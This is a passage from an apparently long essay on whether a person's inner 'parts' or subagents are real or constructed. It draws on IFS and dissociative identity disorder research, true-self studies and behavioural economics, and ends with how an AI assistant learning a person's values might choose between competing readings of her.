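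Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*. They randomly assigned 60 patients with PTSD to either the IFS programme or a nature-based stress reduction programme with the same number of group and individual sessions. The IFS patients attended more group sessions and were more satisfied with them. Symptoms fell significantly in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Sixty patients are too few to rule out a modest difference, but the trial gives no evidence that working with parts is what makes people better.

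Even clear evidence that IFS works would not show that the parts existed before anyone looked for them. Singers may improve when a teacher tells them to send the sound out through the top of the head, though no sound leaves that way. Similarly, Mara might find it easier to be kind to a frightened nine-year-old than to herself, and the kindness might help her whether or not she contains a nine-year-old. Ally and colleagues' results would fit this explanation, since patients who gained more self-compassion and more ability to step back from their thoughts tended to have larger falls in symptoms.

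### The hardest case

In dissociative identity disorder (DID), formerly called multiple personality disorder, a person has two or more distinct identities and reports memory gaps well beyond ordinary forgetting. Each identity may claim not to know what the others have done. If any reported parts exist before a therapist looks for them, these identities seem the most likely to.

On the trauma account, the parts exist before anyone looks for them. A child who suffers severe abuse, often by someone she depends on, copes by keeping the experience apart from the rest of her life. In one version, her personality then divides into parts that carry the memories and parts that deal with daily life and know nothing of the abuse.

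According to the sociocognitive account, films, books, cultural beliefs and suggestive therapists lead people to believe that they consist of several identities. Bachrach and Huntjens (2025), in *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID*, stress that this account does not deny that the patients are ill. They may have violent mood swings and no stable sense of who they are, and a therapist looking for an explanation may interpret each emotional state as an identity. The psychologist Nicholas Spanos argued that the classic symptoms appear without further teaching once a patient follows a few rules. She behaves as if several people shared her body, acts as if the one speaking does not know about the others, and becomes someone else when the therapist gives a signal.

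The rise in reported cases, from 79 in 1970 to about 6,000 in 1986, gives some support to the sociocognitive account, but clinicians may also have become better at recognising a condition they used to miss. The two accounts have moved closer. Supporters of the trauma account accept that culture influences the identities and that some false cases have arisen in treatment. In newer versions of the sociocognitive account, many patients did suffer trauma.

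### Do the identities share memories?

If identities were as separate as patients report, one should not know what another has learned. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, tested this with a method for detecting hidden knowledge. Each patient answered questions about topics such as favourite foods and hobbies, once as an identity that remembered trauma and once as an identity that did not. Two weeks later, the second identity had to press one button for a few words she had just learned and another button for all other words, which included answers the first identity had given.

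The nine patients in the analysis took an average of 487 milliseconds to reject the other identity's answers and 462 to reject irrelevant words. The delay suggests that they recognised the answers, although the identity being tested reported amnesia for them. Healthy people who saw irrelevant words in place of those answers showed no such delay. Twenty-three actors asked to feign DID and hide what they recognised slowed down by the same amount as the patients. The test can therefore show that someone knows something, but not whether she is sincere in denying it.

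*Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory* (Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues, 2021) gives better evidence that patients are not simply pretending. Twelve patients heard one story while in one identity, about being either at home or in a park, then switched to a second identity and heard the other story. About 45 minutes later, back in the first identity, they had to say which details came from the stories. Fourteen actors did the same after inventing two identities and practising for a week or two.

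| Group | Recognised from the first story | Recognised from the second story |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, one story in each identity | 67% | 35% |
| Actors, one story in each identity | 83% | 1% |
| People who heard only the first story | 86% | 2% |
| People who heard both stories | 84% | 88% |

The patients rarely claimed to recognise details that had been in neither story, so they were not just guessing. A patient who wanted to fake amnesia would have had good reason to deny recognising anything, as the actors did. Marsh and colleagues suggest that patients perceive themselves as having an amnesia that they don't really have. Bachrach and Huntjens think that certain beliefs, such as a fear that remembering will drive them mad, may keep patients from trying to remember.

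These results are strong evidence against sealed memories, but not against subagents in general. On the flatmate's account, Mara's planner and thrill-seeker both know where the laptop is and differ only in what they want. Neither experiment tested whether the identities had different goals.

### Can actors imitate an identity?

Other researchers have asked whether someone playing a role can reproduce the bodily differences between identities. In *Fact or Factitious?* (2012), Reinders, Willemsen and colleagues compared 11 patients with 18 healthy women simulating DID, ten of them highly prone to fantasy and eight not. They measured blood flow in the brain while each participant listened to a neutral memory and a traumatic one, first in one identity and then in another. The patients' heart rate, blood pressure and brain activity differed between identities in ways that the simulators did not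 convincingly reproduce. Reinders and colleagues concluded that DID does not have a sociocultural origin.

That conclusion goes too far. The simulators reported no history of trauma, so even their worst memories may have been much milder than the patients'. They also acted only briefly, while the sociocognitive account holds that patients have come to believe in their identities, often over years. An actor who plays a devout woman for an afternoon may not react to a prayer as a believer does, but the believer learned her religion from other people. The study gives good evidence that the patients were not just acting, but it cannot show where their identities came from.

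*Dissociative identity state-dependent working memory in dissociative identity disorder* (Vissia, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) added people with PTSD to the comparison. Participants responded when an item matched one shown a set number of steps earlier. Both the 14 patients with DID and the 16 simulators were about 76 milliseconds slower in their trauma-related identity than in their neutral one, but only the patients missed significantly more matches in the trauma-related identity. In that identity, the patients also lacked activity in two frontal areas that were active in the simulators. People with PTSD lacked it too, though they do not usually report several identities. So some of the difference between a patient's identities may be the difference between a calm person and a traumatised one.

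Boysen and VanBergen (2014), in *Simulation of multiple personalities*, reviewed 20 studies that compared patients with simulators. Several studies found that the two groups differed in symptoms, mental performance and how the identities appeared, and several found that information passed between identities in both groups. The reviewers also found flaws in the studies' methods that weaken these conclusions.

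These experiments usually study only two of a patient's identities, and a difference between those two does not show that the others are separate. Huntjens and colleagues' patients reported an average of almost 13 identities, and one reported 39. Researchers also choose patients who can switch on request between suitable identities. According to *Identity state‐dependent self‐relevance and emotional intensity ratings of words*, it is still unclear whether all of a patient's identities fit into the neutral and trauma-related categories.

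Treatment results do not settle the question either. Bachrach and Huntjens report small effects for a long-established therapy that encourages identities to cooperate and share their memories. Newer therapies that do not treat identities as separate people had much larger effects, but in very small studies without comparison groups. In one of these therapies, schema therapy, the therapist acknowledges the patient's experience but describes her identities as modes, temporary emotional states that everyone has. Six of eight patients no longer met the criteria for DID at follow-up. This might be because they never had separate identities, or because the therapy brought them together.

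### A mind with more than one spokesman

In *Speaking for Our Selves* (1989), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey and Dennett offered a way to take multiple identities seriously without assuming that a patient contains several little people. They compared a person to a termite colony, which builds and defends its home as if it had a purpose, although no termite is in charge. Unlike the colony, a person also has to explain herself to others, so Humphrey and Dennett thought a mind needs something like a head of state, who speaks for the country without running it and whose speeches influence what the country becomes.

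Humphrey and Dennett's "Speaking for Our Selves" suggests that a child begins without a self and tries out several, one of which usually becomes the mind's regular spokesman. If a child suffers terrible abuse, she may not be able to live with any single story about herself, and several spokesmen may take turns. Each would then be a self in the same sense that an ordinary self is, since Dennett thought of an ordinary self as an abstraction, like a centre of gravity, around which a person's story is organised.

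An identity can therefore be both a kind of fiction and a real feature of how someone behaves, but this does not settle when it began. One of Humphrey and Dennett's conditions for a convincing case of multiple personality was that the division had generally occurred before the patient entered therapy. They knew of no case that had been shown to meet all their conditions.

### When a description becomes true

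The philosopher Ian Hacking described how classifying people can change them. A person who learns that doctors have a name for people like her may begin to think and act differently. The doctors may then have to revise their description, which changes their patients again. Hacking called this the looping effect, and multiple personality was one of his main examples. Nineteenth-century doctors typically described patients with two personalities, far fewer than patients report today.

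Suppose that in January Mara has only a habit of picking up her phone when she sees it. If her flatmate hides it, she feels for it on the shelf and then opens her textbook. A therapist asks what this part of her wants, and Mara says excitement. She starts to notice whenever she is bored, tells friends her thrill-seeker is acting up, and promises it a night out if it leaves her alone until Friday. By December, when her flatmate hides the phone, Mara looks for the laptop, because she now believes that part of her cannot do without excitement. Mentioning the thrill-seeker may now make a description of her evenings shorter, which it did not do in January.

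Sotala's account of meditation suggests how this could happen. A person who is pleased to notice that her attention has wandered rewards whatever noticed it, so it becomes more likely to act again. A therapist's interest might strengthen a part in the same way, and so might an AI that asked Mara about her thrill-seeker every night. The way a person thinks about parts can also make them feel less separate. For about 20 years, one man thought of himself as a rider struggling to control an elephant, and he often felt that he was not in charge of his own actions. As he began to think about how the rider and elephant were related, he stopped feeling that they were separate. This is only one person's recollection, and he may have changed his description because he already felt less divided.

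An interpreter cannot use the looping effect to create whatever part she likes. Telling Mara that she has an inner mathematician will not enable her to prove theorems. The description has to build on something Mara already does, such as picking up her phone, and she has to find it worth using. If the description does start to guide her behavior, a constructivist is right that the part exists because of an interpreter, but the part no longer depends on what that interpreter thinks. Even if the therapist changed her mind about the thrill-seeker in December, Mara would still look for the laptop.

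### How to tell discovery from invention

Two interviewers could separately ask Mara about her parts, neither knowing what she had told the other. If the parts were already there, both interviewers should find the same ones. But if both were trained in IFS, they might agree only because their training leads them to find a manager, a firefighter and an exile in almost anyone. People who use a related technique, in which a person lets one inner voice speak at a time, report that the voices are organised in much the same way in most people. This similarity could come from how minds work or from the technique.

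It would therefore be better to have two interviewers with different theories each interview the same 20 people, then ask a judge to work out which two lists of parts came from the same person. A judge who paired the lists at random would get one pair right on average, so ten correct pairs would be far better than chance. Even that might show only that the same worries came up both times. To check, a third interviewer could ask the same people what they wanted without mentioning parts. If the judge could match these lists to the earlier ones just as well, the interviewers would have found stable desires but no evidence of a stable split.

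Mara would still remember the first interview during the second, and might repeat parts she had invented in the first. Researchers could check for this by comparing her answers with a diary from before either interview and with her behaviour a year later.

| Evidence | If the parts already existed | If she made them up to answer | If the description came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary from before the interviews | Fits the parts | No special fit | No special fit |
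| Two separate interviews, if she could forget the first | Same parts | Different parts, unless the interviewers share a theory | Different parts at first |
| Behaviour a year later | Fits the parts | No special fit | Fits the parts she went on using |

None of the experiments on DID described above included this test. Marsh and colleagues came closest, because the researcher who assessed the patients and actors did not know which were which. She found no significant difference between them in apparent amnesia, posture or voice, though the patients tended to seem to have more distinct identities. All four actors who took a standard diagnostic interview met its criteria for DID. That is a reason to be cautious about relying on interviews, but it does not show whether a second interviewer would have found the same identities in the same patient.

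An early diary would not be enough if Mara had already learned about parts from films or friends, so the best evidence might come from children. Bachrach and Huntjens note that nobody has done a prospective study of how DID develops. Most patients say their symptoms began between the ages of five and eight, but they are recalling this as adults. Researchers could instead follow children who have suffered abuse and record how they speak about themselves before anyone mentions parts. They would have to word their questions carefully, since asking a child who else lives inside her may well lead her to invent someone.

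## Do observers' own values decide which part they call the real person?

People who divide a person into parts often rank the parts too. Mara's flatmate might say that the planner is the real Mara and the thrill-seeker is only a weakness. Plato thought that reason should rule the rest of the soul, and in the IFS outline the Self leads the parts. Such a ranking is a further claim, because a list of parts and their goals does not determine which part represents the person. Psychologists have found that observers tend to pick the part they approve of as the real person. This would support constructivism about subagents if the observers' values also shaped the list of parts.

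### A man divided about his desires

In 2011, the philosopher Joshua Knobe wrote about Mark Pierpont, a devotee of the "ex-gay" movement who was still in conflict over his homosexual desires. Some would say the real Pierpont is the one who has thought about his life and rejects those desires, while others would say it is the one who has the desires, and that he learned his convictions from other people. *The True Self* (2011), a blog post about the case on The Dish, quotes Knobe's suggestion that people decide by asking which lives are worth living. On this view, someone who values gay relationships will find the true Pierpont in his desires.

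Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested in three studies whether observers' own values affect what they see as a person's true self. In one, participants read about a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with other men. Liberals were more likely to place his true self in the desire, and conservatives in the belief. Participants therefore did not follow a general rule that the true self lies in a person's considered beliefs, or one that it lies in his feelings.

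Liberals and conservatives may also disagree about facts, such as whether people are born with their sexual orientation. Someone who thinks they are might call the desire deeper without approving of it. The other two studies help here because they covered many kinds of behaviour.

### Changes for better and for worse

In the first study, 130 people read 12 short stories about someone whose behaviour had changed. Four of the changes were morally good, four were bad and four were neutral, such as a switch between a Mac and a PC. For each moral change, other participants read the reverse. For example, some read about a man who had begun to treat ethnic minorities with respect, and others read about a man who had begun to mistreat them. Participants said whether each change came from the character's "true self", from his "surface self" (what he had learned from society or others) or from neither.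 They also rated how true the character was now being to the deepest part of himself.

They credited the true self more often when the change was good. The effect size, partial eta squared, was 0.39 for the choice and 0.33 for the rating. This is roughly the share of variation in answers associated with the kind of change, excluding variation attributed to other factors.

In the second study, 201 self-described liberals and conservatives rated changes that fitted liberal or conservative values, such as beginning to care about the environment or becoming religious. Each group saw the true self more in changes towards its own values, but the effect size was only 0.04 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.11).

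Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. The difference between good and bad changes was smaller than in the original studies but still large, at 0.20 for the choice and 0.22 for the rating. The political effect was much larger than in the original, at 0.35. The table gives average ratings, on a nine-point scale, of how much each change showed the person's true self emerging.

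| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 160 independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

American politics may have become more divided in the time between the two studies, but Lee and Feldman also changed the design by letting people call themselves independent. This removed those with weaker loyalties from the comparison between liberals and conservatives.

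Participants' politics affected their ratings of the conservative changes more than their ratings of the liberal ones. The average rating for conservative changes fell from 7.03 among the most conservative participants to 4.34 among the most liberal, while the average for liberal changes rose only from 5.54 to 6.22. One likely reason is that the liberal changes included a greedy person becoming generous and a vandal leaving abortion clinics alone, changes that many conservatives would also welcome.

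People tend to see the true self as good, but there are exceptions. About 65 per cent of participants credited the true self when someone overcame alcoholism, and 35 per cent when someone became an alcoholic. But when a boss changed for the better, 44 per cent credited the true self, compared with 59 per cent when a boss changed for the worse. Although participants were less willing overall to trace bad changes to the true self, on average they still did so for just over half of them.

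### Misanthropes, assassins and nations

In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues tested whether only optimists, or only Americans, think that people are good deep down. Americans with a low opinion of humanity were more likely to predict that a reformed person would go back to behaving badly, but they were just as inclined as other people to attribute improvements to the true self. The most misanthropic gave improvements an average rating of 5.92 out of 9, and changes for the worse 4.10.

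De Freitas and colleagues also asked about weakness of will, without mentioning a true self. Their participants read about people such as John, a professional assassin. In one version, he decides to look for a peaceful job, but the next day the money sways him and he kills again. In the other, he decides to go on killing, but the next day a feeling that it is wrong sways him and he looks for a peaceful job. John acts against his considered decision in both versions, yet participants were much more willing to call it weakness of will when he killed. Even the most misanthropic participants showed this pattern.

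In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) trace this difference to beliefs about the true self. They give the same explanation for similar differences in how people judge what someone values, whether he is happy and whether he deserves praise. If they are right, Mara's flatmate may call her evenings on the phone a weakness partly because the flatmate values exams. If Mara had planned to spend her evenings cheating customers but a textbook kept distracting her, the flatmate might have said that the distraction showed her better nature.

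For the cross-cultural test, De Freitas and colleagues used the original 12 stories and analysed answers from 551 people in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. Participants in all four countries credited the true self more with good changes than with bad ones, and the size of the gap did not differ significantly between countries. The countries did differ in how often participants credited the true self overall. Americans credited it with an average of 2.51 of the four good changes, and Colombians with 1.68.

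This is good evidence that the tendency extends beyond America, but not that it is universal. The International Cognition & Culture Institute's *Anthropological doubts about the moral “true self”* points out that since a 1938 essay by Marcel Mauss, anthropologists have disputed that the self is a universal category. A questionnaire that offers "true self" as an answer cannot show that people would have used the idea unprompted. Strohminger, a psychologist who wrote about the true self with Knobe and Newman, accepts in *Nina Strohminger’s response* that university samples may differ from rural populations, and claims only that the idea appears in several quite different cultures.

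People do the same with things that have no inner self. When De Freitas and other colleagues described a nation with good laws in some regions and bad laws in others, participants tended to say that the good laws reflected the nation's true essence, though they had no reason to think those laws were older, more widespread or harder to repeal.

The same habit weakens one argument for IFS, that the Self was there all along because many clients report finding a compassionate Self beneath their parts. Most people already think well of what lies deepest in them. Lee and Feldman's participants rated their own true selves, on average, 83 out of 100 for being morally good and 15 for being morally bad. Clients with that belief would probably call a compassionate state their Self whether or not it was separate from the parts.

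### Might the true self still be something real?

Strohminger, Knobe and Newman concluded that the true self is "radically subjective" and so not a scientific concept. Strohminger says that they added this conclusion only because their editor insisted, and that they would have preferred to stay neutral about whether true selves exist.

Brent Strickland defended a realist answer in the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *Is there really no such thing as the true self?*. He supposes that the mind has separable parts with competing desires, and that some of these desires aim at a meaningful life. "True self" might refer to that group of desires even if people are wrong about much of what they say about it. In the same way, the Vikings' word for lightning referred to lightning, although they thought Thor threw it.

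Strickland can also explain why observers project their own values. An observer who does not know what gives another person's life meaning may do best to guess that it is whatever gives her own life meaning. He thinks researchers could check such guesses by asking people what makes their lives meaningful, or by asking dying people what they regret. He cites the Australian nurse Bronnie Ware, whose dying patients often regretted working too much and seeing too little of their friends.

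If observers were only guessing, they should change their minds when they learn more. The participants who read about the man with homosexual desires knew what he believed and what he wanted, and still disagreed. Strickland could reply that they did not know which of the two gave his life meaning. But he also allows that a person may loudly profess values that contradict his own deep moral sense, so it is hard to see what the man could say to settle the matter. Deathbed regrets are not a neutral test either, because a dying person no longer needs money and can easily regret the hours he spent earning it. He may also be judging his life by the values of its last month.

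Strohminger is open to the more modest view that each person's idea of their own true self reflects something coherent, such as their personal values. She would then drop the term "true self", because it suggests a deep reality inside the person.

### An economist's true self

Economists have had a similar dispute, in which the part favoured as the real person is the consistent one. They traditionally assumed that people have stable preferences that do not depend on context, and are better off when they get more of what they prefer. Psychologists then showed that choices often change with details that should not matter. If cafeteria customers take more of whatever is at the front of the counter, an economist can't tell from their choices alone whether they would be better off with cake or fruit.

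Behavioural welfare economists usually treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. They try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly, and count satisfying those preferences as making her better off. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes each person is divided into a rational agent with consistent preferences and a surrounding psychological shell that distorts what the agent sees and does. This split is unusual because only the inner agent has goals.

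Infante and colleagues argue that behavioural welfare economists claim to help people by those people's own standards, because they do not want to impose their own views. This requires each person to have preferences that her mistakes are hiding. Suppose a customer called Joe takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when it is not. To find his hidden preference, we imagine a version of Joe with full information, unlimited reasoning and complete self-control, whom Infante and colleagues call SuperReasoner.

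Nothing guarantees that SuperReasoner would choose the same dessert wherever the cake was. Joe takes cake because he sees it and feels like eating it, not because he has miscalculated, and an excellent reasoner could also feel more like eating cake when it was in front of him. Reasoning better would help Joe work out how many calories the cake contained, but not how much he wanted it. Removing every error from his reasoning might therefore leave his preferences as dependent on where the cake was as before.

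A psychologist can explain Joe's choices by how the display affects his attention and appetite, without assuming that he has a hidden preference between cake and fruit. Infante and colleagues conclude that economists have assumed an inner agent because their theory of welfare requires one, and that psychology does not support this assumption.

### Can economists do without the inner agent?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned this conclusion. He took the critics to be making three claims: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. He thought each was open to doubt. In particular, economists can evaluate choices by imagining a person who makes no mistakes, without claiming that such an agent exists inside the real person,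 just as a teacher can mark a child's sums without supposing that there is a perfect mathematician inside the child.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied in *‘On the Econ within’* that Hausman's defence still relies on a model of an inner rational agent, though they acknowledged that he does not fully endorse behavioural welfare economics. The comparison with sums helps to show why his defence might need one. The teacher does not need an inner mathematician because arithmetic supplies the right answer, but no such subject settles what Joe should prefer about cake, so a preference can be his correct one only if something about Joe makes it so.

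Hausman's position is strongest when someone has a false belief. If Joe takes the cake because he thinks it contains no sugar, we can tell him that it does and see whether he puts it back. Similarly, if Mara picks up her phone expecting to spend ten minutes on it and looks up two hours later, a timer might change what she does, and she would probably agree that it had corrected a mistake. Neither case requires an inner agent. But if she sets the timer, hears it and carries on, an observer who still calls the evening a mistake needs a reason other than a false belief.

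Another defence is that we can purify Joe's preferences by making them coherent, rather than by appealing to good reasoning. We ask which of his attitudes conflict and what he would have to change to remove the conflict. This does not require an inner agent, because coherence is a relation between attitudes Joe already has. But there may be several ways to become coherent. Joe could always take cake or always take fruit. He could also decide that cake at the front and cake at the back are different options, in which case his preferences were coherent all along. The requirement to be coherent does not determine which of these he should choose, and his existing attitudes may not either. Until Joe decides, there may be no fact about which dessert would be better for him by his own standards.

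Infante and colleagues' objection therefore counts against the claim that everyone has a consistent self beneath their errors. It does not show that people never make mistakes about what they want, or that they have no parts. If one part of Joe loved cake and another wanted to be healthy, he would also have no single consistent set of preferences to recover.

### Agreeing on the parts and disagreeing about the person

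The experiments on the true self cannot show that observers invent parts, because the researchers supplied the parts. Every participant who read about the man with homosexual desires was told that he also had an opposing belief. Liberals and conservatives agreed on that division but disagreed about which side was really him.

Someone can also accept the conflict without calling either side the real person. In a reply to Knobe that The Dish quotes, Noah Millman bet that Pierpont himself would say the "real" him was the one in conflict, since both the desires and their repression came from him.

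People can also agree on which part of a person to rank highest without agreeing on how to split the person into parts, as Mara's brother, flatmate and doctor do when they all side with her wish to study. If all three came to think that exams were a waste of youth, they might decide that the real Mara was the one on the phone, but their new values would give them no reason to change their predictions about what she does when the phone is in a drawer.

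| Evidence | What it shows about the split | What it shows about the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mara finds another source of amusement when someone hides her phone | Something in her pursues a goal, though perhaps not a separate part | Nothing |
| Interviewers with different theories find the same parts | The parts may have existed before the interviews | Nothing |
| An intervention in the brain changes one goal and leaves the others alone | The goals depend on partly separate machinery | Nothing |
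| Liberals and conservatives choose different true selves for the same man | Nothing, because both groups know what the sides are | Observers' values affect it |
| Mara says the next day that she wishes she had studied | She has a desire that opposed the phone, or has one now | She takes that side, at least in the morning |
| Mara puts the phone away once she learns how long she has spent on it | Little, because a single agent would also respond to the fact | Some of her phone use was a mistake by her own standards |

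People often bring their rankings into a split through the words they use. "Weakness" does not name a goal that a part could have, and using the word already takes a side. The same is true of the brother's "slips" and the economists' "shell". An interpreter can check for this by describing each part only by what it pursues and when it acts. If the resulting description makes no predictions, the original was only a ranking. "The part that looks for amusement after seven" passes this check, because it gives the same predictions about Mara's evenings whether we think the part is ruining her future or keeping her sane.

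A constructivist could still argue that values influence which parts people notice. An observer who thinks all leisure is idleness might put Mara's boredom, tiredness and loneliness into one lazy part, while someone who cares about her friendships might list loneliness separately. To test this, researchers could give people with different values the same diary, without mentioning parts, and ask them to group the entries by what the writer seemed to want, and only afterwards ask which group was most truly her. If the groupings differed according to people's values, those values would be affecting the split. They would still need to check whether the groupings predicted the next month of the diary equally well, because some people's values might help them notice something that was there.

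## What should an AI that learns a person's values do under each answer?

An AI assistant that is helping Mara with her evenings has to act tonight, even though her brother, flatmate and doctor may disagree about her for years. Suppose that at seven o'clock it can block her phone until nine, remind her about the exam, or leave her alone. The table gives invented scores for how good each option would be for her.

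| Reading | Block | Nudge | Leave alone | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent who slips | 10 | 6 | 0 | Block |
| Planner and thrill-seeker | 10 | 11 | 6 | Nudge |
| Rested and tired selves | 8 | 9 | 13 | Leave alone |

The brother's Mara scores the acts 10, 6 and 0. The flatmate's reading adds the scores of two parts, a planner who gives those same scores and a thrill-seeker who gives 0, 5 and 6. The doctor's reading adds the scores of a rested self, who gives 8, 6 and 3, and a tired self, who gives 0, 3 and 10. Each reading recommends a different act. What the assistant should do depends on why three readings are still available.

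### If one split is correct

A strong realist thinks at most one of these readings is correct, so the assistant has to act before it knows which, if any, is right. It can give each reading a probability and choose the act with the highest expected score. If the three are equally likely, blocking the phone scores 9.3 on average, nudging 8.7 and leaving her alone 6.3, so it should block the phone.

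The assistant would do better to find out which reading is correct. It could then always choose the best act and average 11.3 points an evening, 2 more than it could without knowing. With 60 evenings left before the exam, it could use 14 for experiments, such as hiding the phone or suggesting a nap on evenings picked at random, that would each lower Mara's score by 3 points. If the experiments settled the question, she would lose 42 points during them and gain 92 over the other 46 evenings.

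The main danger for a strong realist is that the assistant settles on the wrong division of Mara into subagents. Suppose it decides after a few weeks that the brother is right, and blocks the phone every night. It then can't observe what Mara does when the phone is available, so it may never discover that she is exhausted. To catch the mistake, it would have to keep leaving the phone unblocked on some evenings, even when its confidence was high.

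More data can't correct the assistant if the right answer is not among those it can represent. *AutoToM* (2025) presents a method that infers what people think and want, using a model of their mental variables, such as beliefs and goals, and how these lead to action. The method builds such models automatically, but it can still infer only the variables a model includes. *MindZero* (2026) describes a method for helping people while observing what they do, which infers a single mental state that can include beliefs and goals. A system of this kind might detect that Mara's goal had changed by eight o'clock. But unless its model could represent two parts of her, it could not infer that they had wanted different things all evening.

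### Two selves and a video feed

Researchers who study recommender systems, which choose what people see on platforms such as YouTube, deliberately split the user into parts in some of their models. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a user to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, while she is hoping the host will move the bowl.

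The user in their model has an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. After each video, system 1 pulls her straight into the next one with probability *p*. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 still wants more after each video with probability *q*. Each video it wants is worth *v* to it on average, and once it stops wanting more, every later video is worth nothing to it. The time each video takes would have been worth *W* elsewhere.

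expected number of videos = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected value to system 2 = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected value is negative, she stays away from the platform.

Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1. On a feed with *q* = 0.75 and *p* = 0, she watches four videos on average, wants all of them, and gains 4. On a feed where *p* and *q* are both 0.6, she also watches four on average, but she wants 2.5 of them and gains 1. A platform that looks only at average session length can't tell the two feeds apart.

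Longer sessions can even be a sign that she is getting less value from them. If *q* stays at 0.5 and the platform raises *p* from 0 to two-thirds, her sessions grow from two videos to four while their value to her falls from 2 to 0. If *p* rises any further, she quits.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they had wanted to spend on a platform, or adding breaks to see who leaves. A user whom only system 1 is keeping there will often leave once a break lets system 2 take over. But Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can't tell from data alone what is keeping a user there, and also needs some idea of how breaks affect people.

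Kleinberg and colleagues also choose whose preferences count. They note that one might say a person has two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat system 2's as the "actual" ones. This has the same effect as economists' belief in an inner rational agent, though Kleinberg and colleagues present it as a perspective they have chosen. In Mara's case, a designer who accepts the flatmate's split but counts only the planner is left with scores of 10, 6 and 0, and blocks the phone just as her brother would.

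A model can represent temptation without positing any selves. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) score each film or video for each user on enrichment, the value she gets from it, and temptation, its immediate appeal. She chooses whatever has the highest weighted average of the two, and her rating afterwards also depends on a weighted average of them. The model doesn't specify what enrichment and temptation are or whether different selves produce them.

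The AI still has to determine which score is which. Swapping the labels "enrichment" and "temptation", along with their weights, would leave every choice and rating the same. Anwar and colleagues rule out the swap by assuming that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it, because rating involves more reflection. The assumption is plausible, but someone who gives a worthy documentary five stars may only be describing the person she would like to be.

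Anwar and colleagues also point out that recommending something enriching is useless if the person doesn't watch it. One of them rented a Netflix DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, and returned it unwatched four months later. That author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do. A good recommendation therefore depends on what the person would do otherwise. Anwar and colleagues argue that when a student is avoiding revision, a platform should offer the least tempting items it has, or nothing. But on the doctor's reading, Mara needs rest and would get little from an evening of revision, so the system would have to interpret her before it could apply this advice.

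### If several splits survive all the evidence

On the pattern view, two ways of dividing Mara into subagents may still predict her behavior equally well after the assistant has collected data for years. If it waited until only one was left, it might never act. It would also have less reason to choose by expected score, because the probability that a division is the correct one means little if several are equally correct.

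Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart* offers one approach to this situation. It is a series of posts about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises it. The usual fear is that an AI will learn a close approximation of a person's true values and then push the world into a state where the approximation fails. The final post, *Goodhart*, argues that people are physical systems with no single set of true values for an AI to find. Even someone who knew the exact state of a person's brain could interpret what that person wants in more than one way. We can compare inferred values only with other inferred values.

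He suggests that an AI could learn many models of a person and compare what they imply about her preferences. It should model her as she wants to be modelled, and avoid pushing the world into situations where the models conflict badly. These models are descriptions of the whole person, not subagents, just as two engineers' descriptions of one thermostat are not two agents inside it. The three readings of Mara are three models, but only two of them divide her into parts.

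The reason to avoid plans on which the models disagree is clearest when a plan is unusual. Suppose an unusual plan scores 3 under nine of the assistant's ten models of Mara and 500 under the tenth, while a familiar plan scores 8 under all ten. The unusual plan has the higher average, 52.7. If exactly one model were true and each was equally likely, a one-in-ten chance of something so good might be worth taking. But if all ten are acceptable descriptions of Mara, the 500 is more likely to come from applying the tenth model outside the situations it fits.

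A cautious assistant could choose the act whose largest regret across the readings is smallest. An act's regret on a given reading is how far its score falls below the best score available on that reading.

| Act | One agent | Planner and thrill-seeker | Rested and tired | Largest regret | Largest regret if the doctor's scores triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Nudge | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
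| Leave alone | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The assistant would nudge Mara, even though blocking the phone had the higher expected score. So a strong realist and someone who holds the pattern view could agree on every number in the first table and still have reason to act differently.

This compromise depends on the size of the doctor's points compared with everyone else's. If we multiply the scores on the doctor's reading by less than 0.8, the assistant should block the phone. If we multiply them by anything between 0.8 and 2.5, it should nudge Mara, and above 2.5 it should leave her alone. Whoever sets the scale can therefore get any of the three acts.

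The assistant could instead rescale each reading's scores so that the best act gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It would then nudge Mara whatever the original scales were. Now suppose it could also sell her phone, which would score 5 for the brother, 6 for the flatmate and −7 for the doctor. None of them would recommend this, but the −7 widens the range of the doctor's scores from 5 to 20. Rescaling then shrinks the differences between the doctor's other scores, so the assistant should block the phone instead of nudging Mara. Like the diner who changes his order because of the frog's legs, it would change its choice because of an option it didn't take.

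Voting uses only how the acts rank under each reading, so it doesn't require scales. Nudging beats each of the other acts by two readings to one. But if someone adds a reading with a hungry self and another with a lonely self, both with the same ranking of the acts as the doctor's, leaving her alone wins by three to two. So before counting votes, the assistant would have to know when two readings are different enough to have separate votes.

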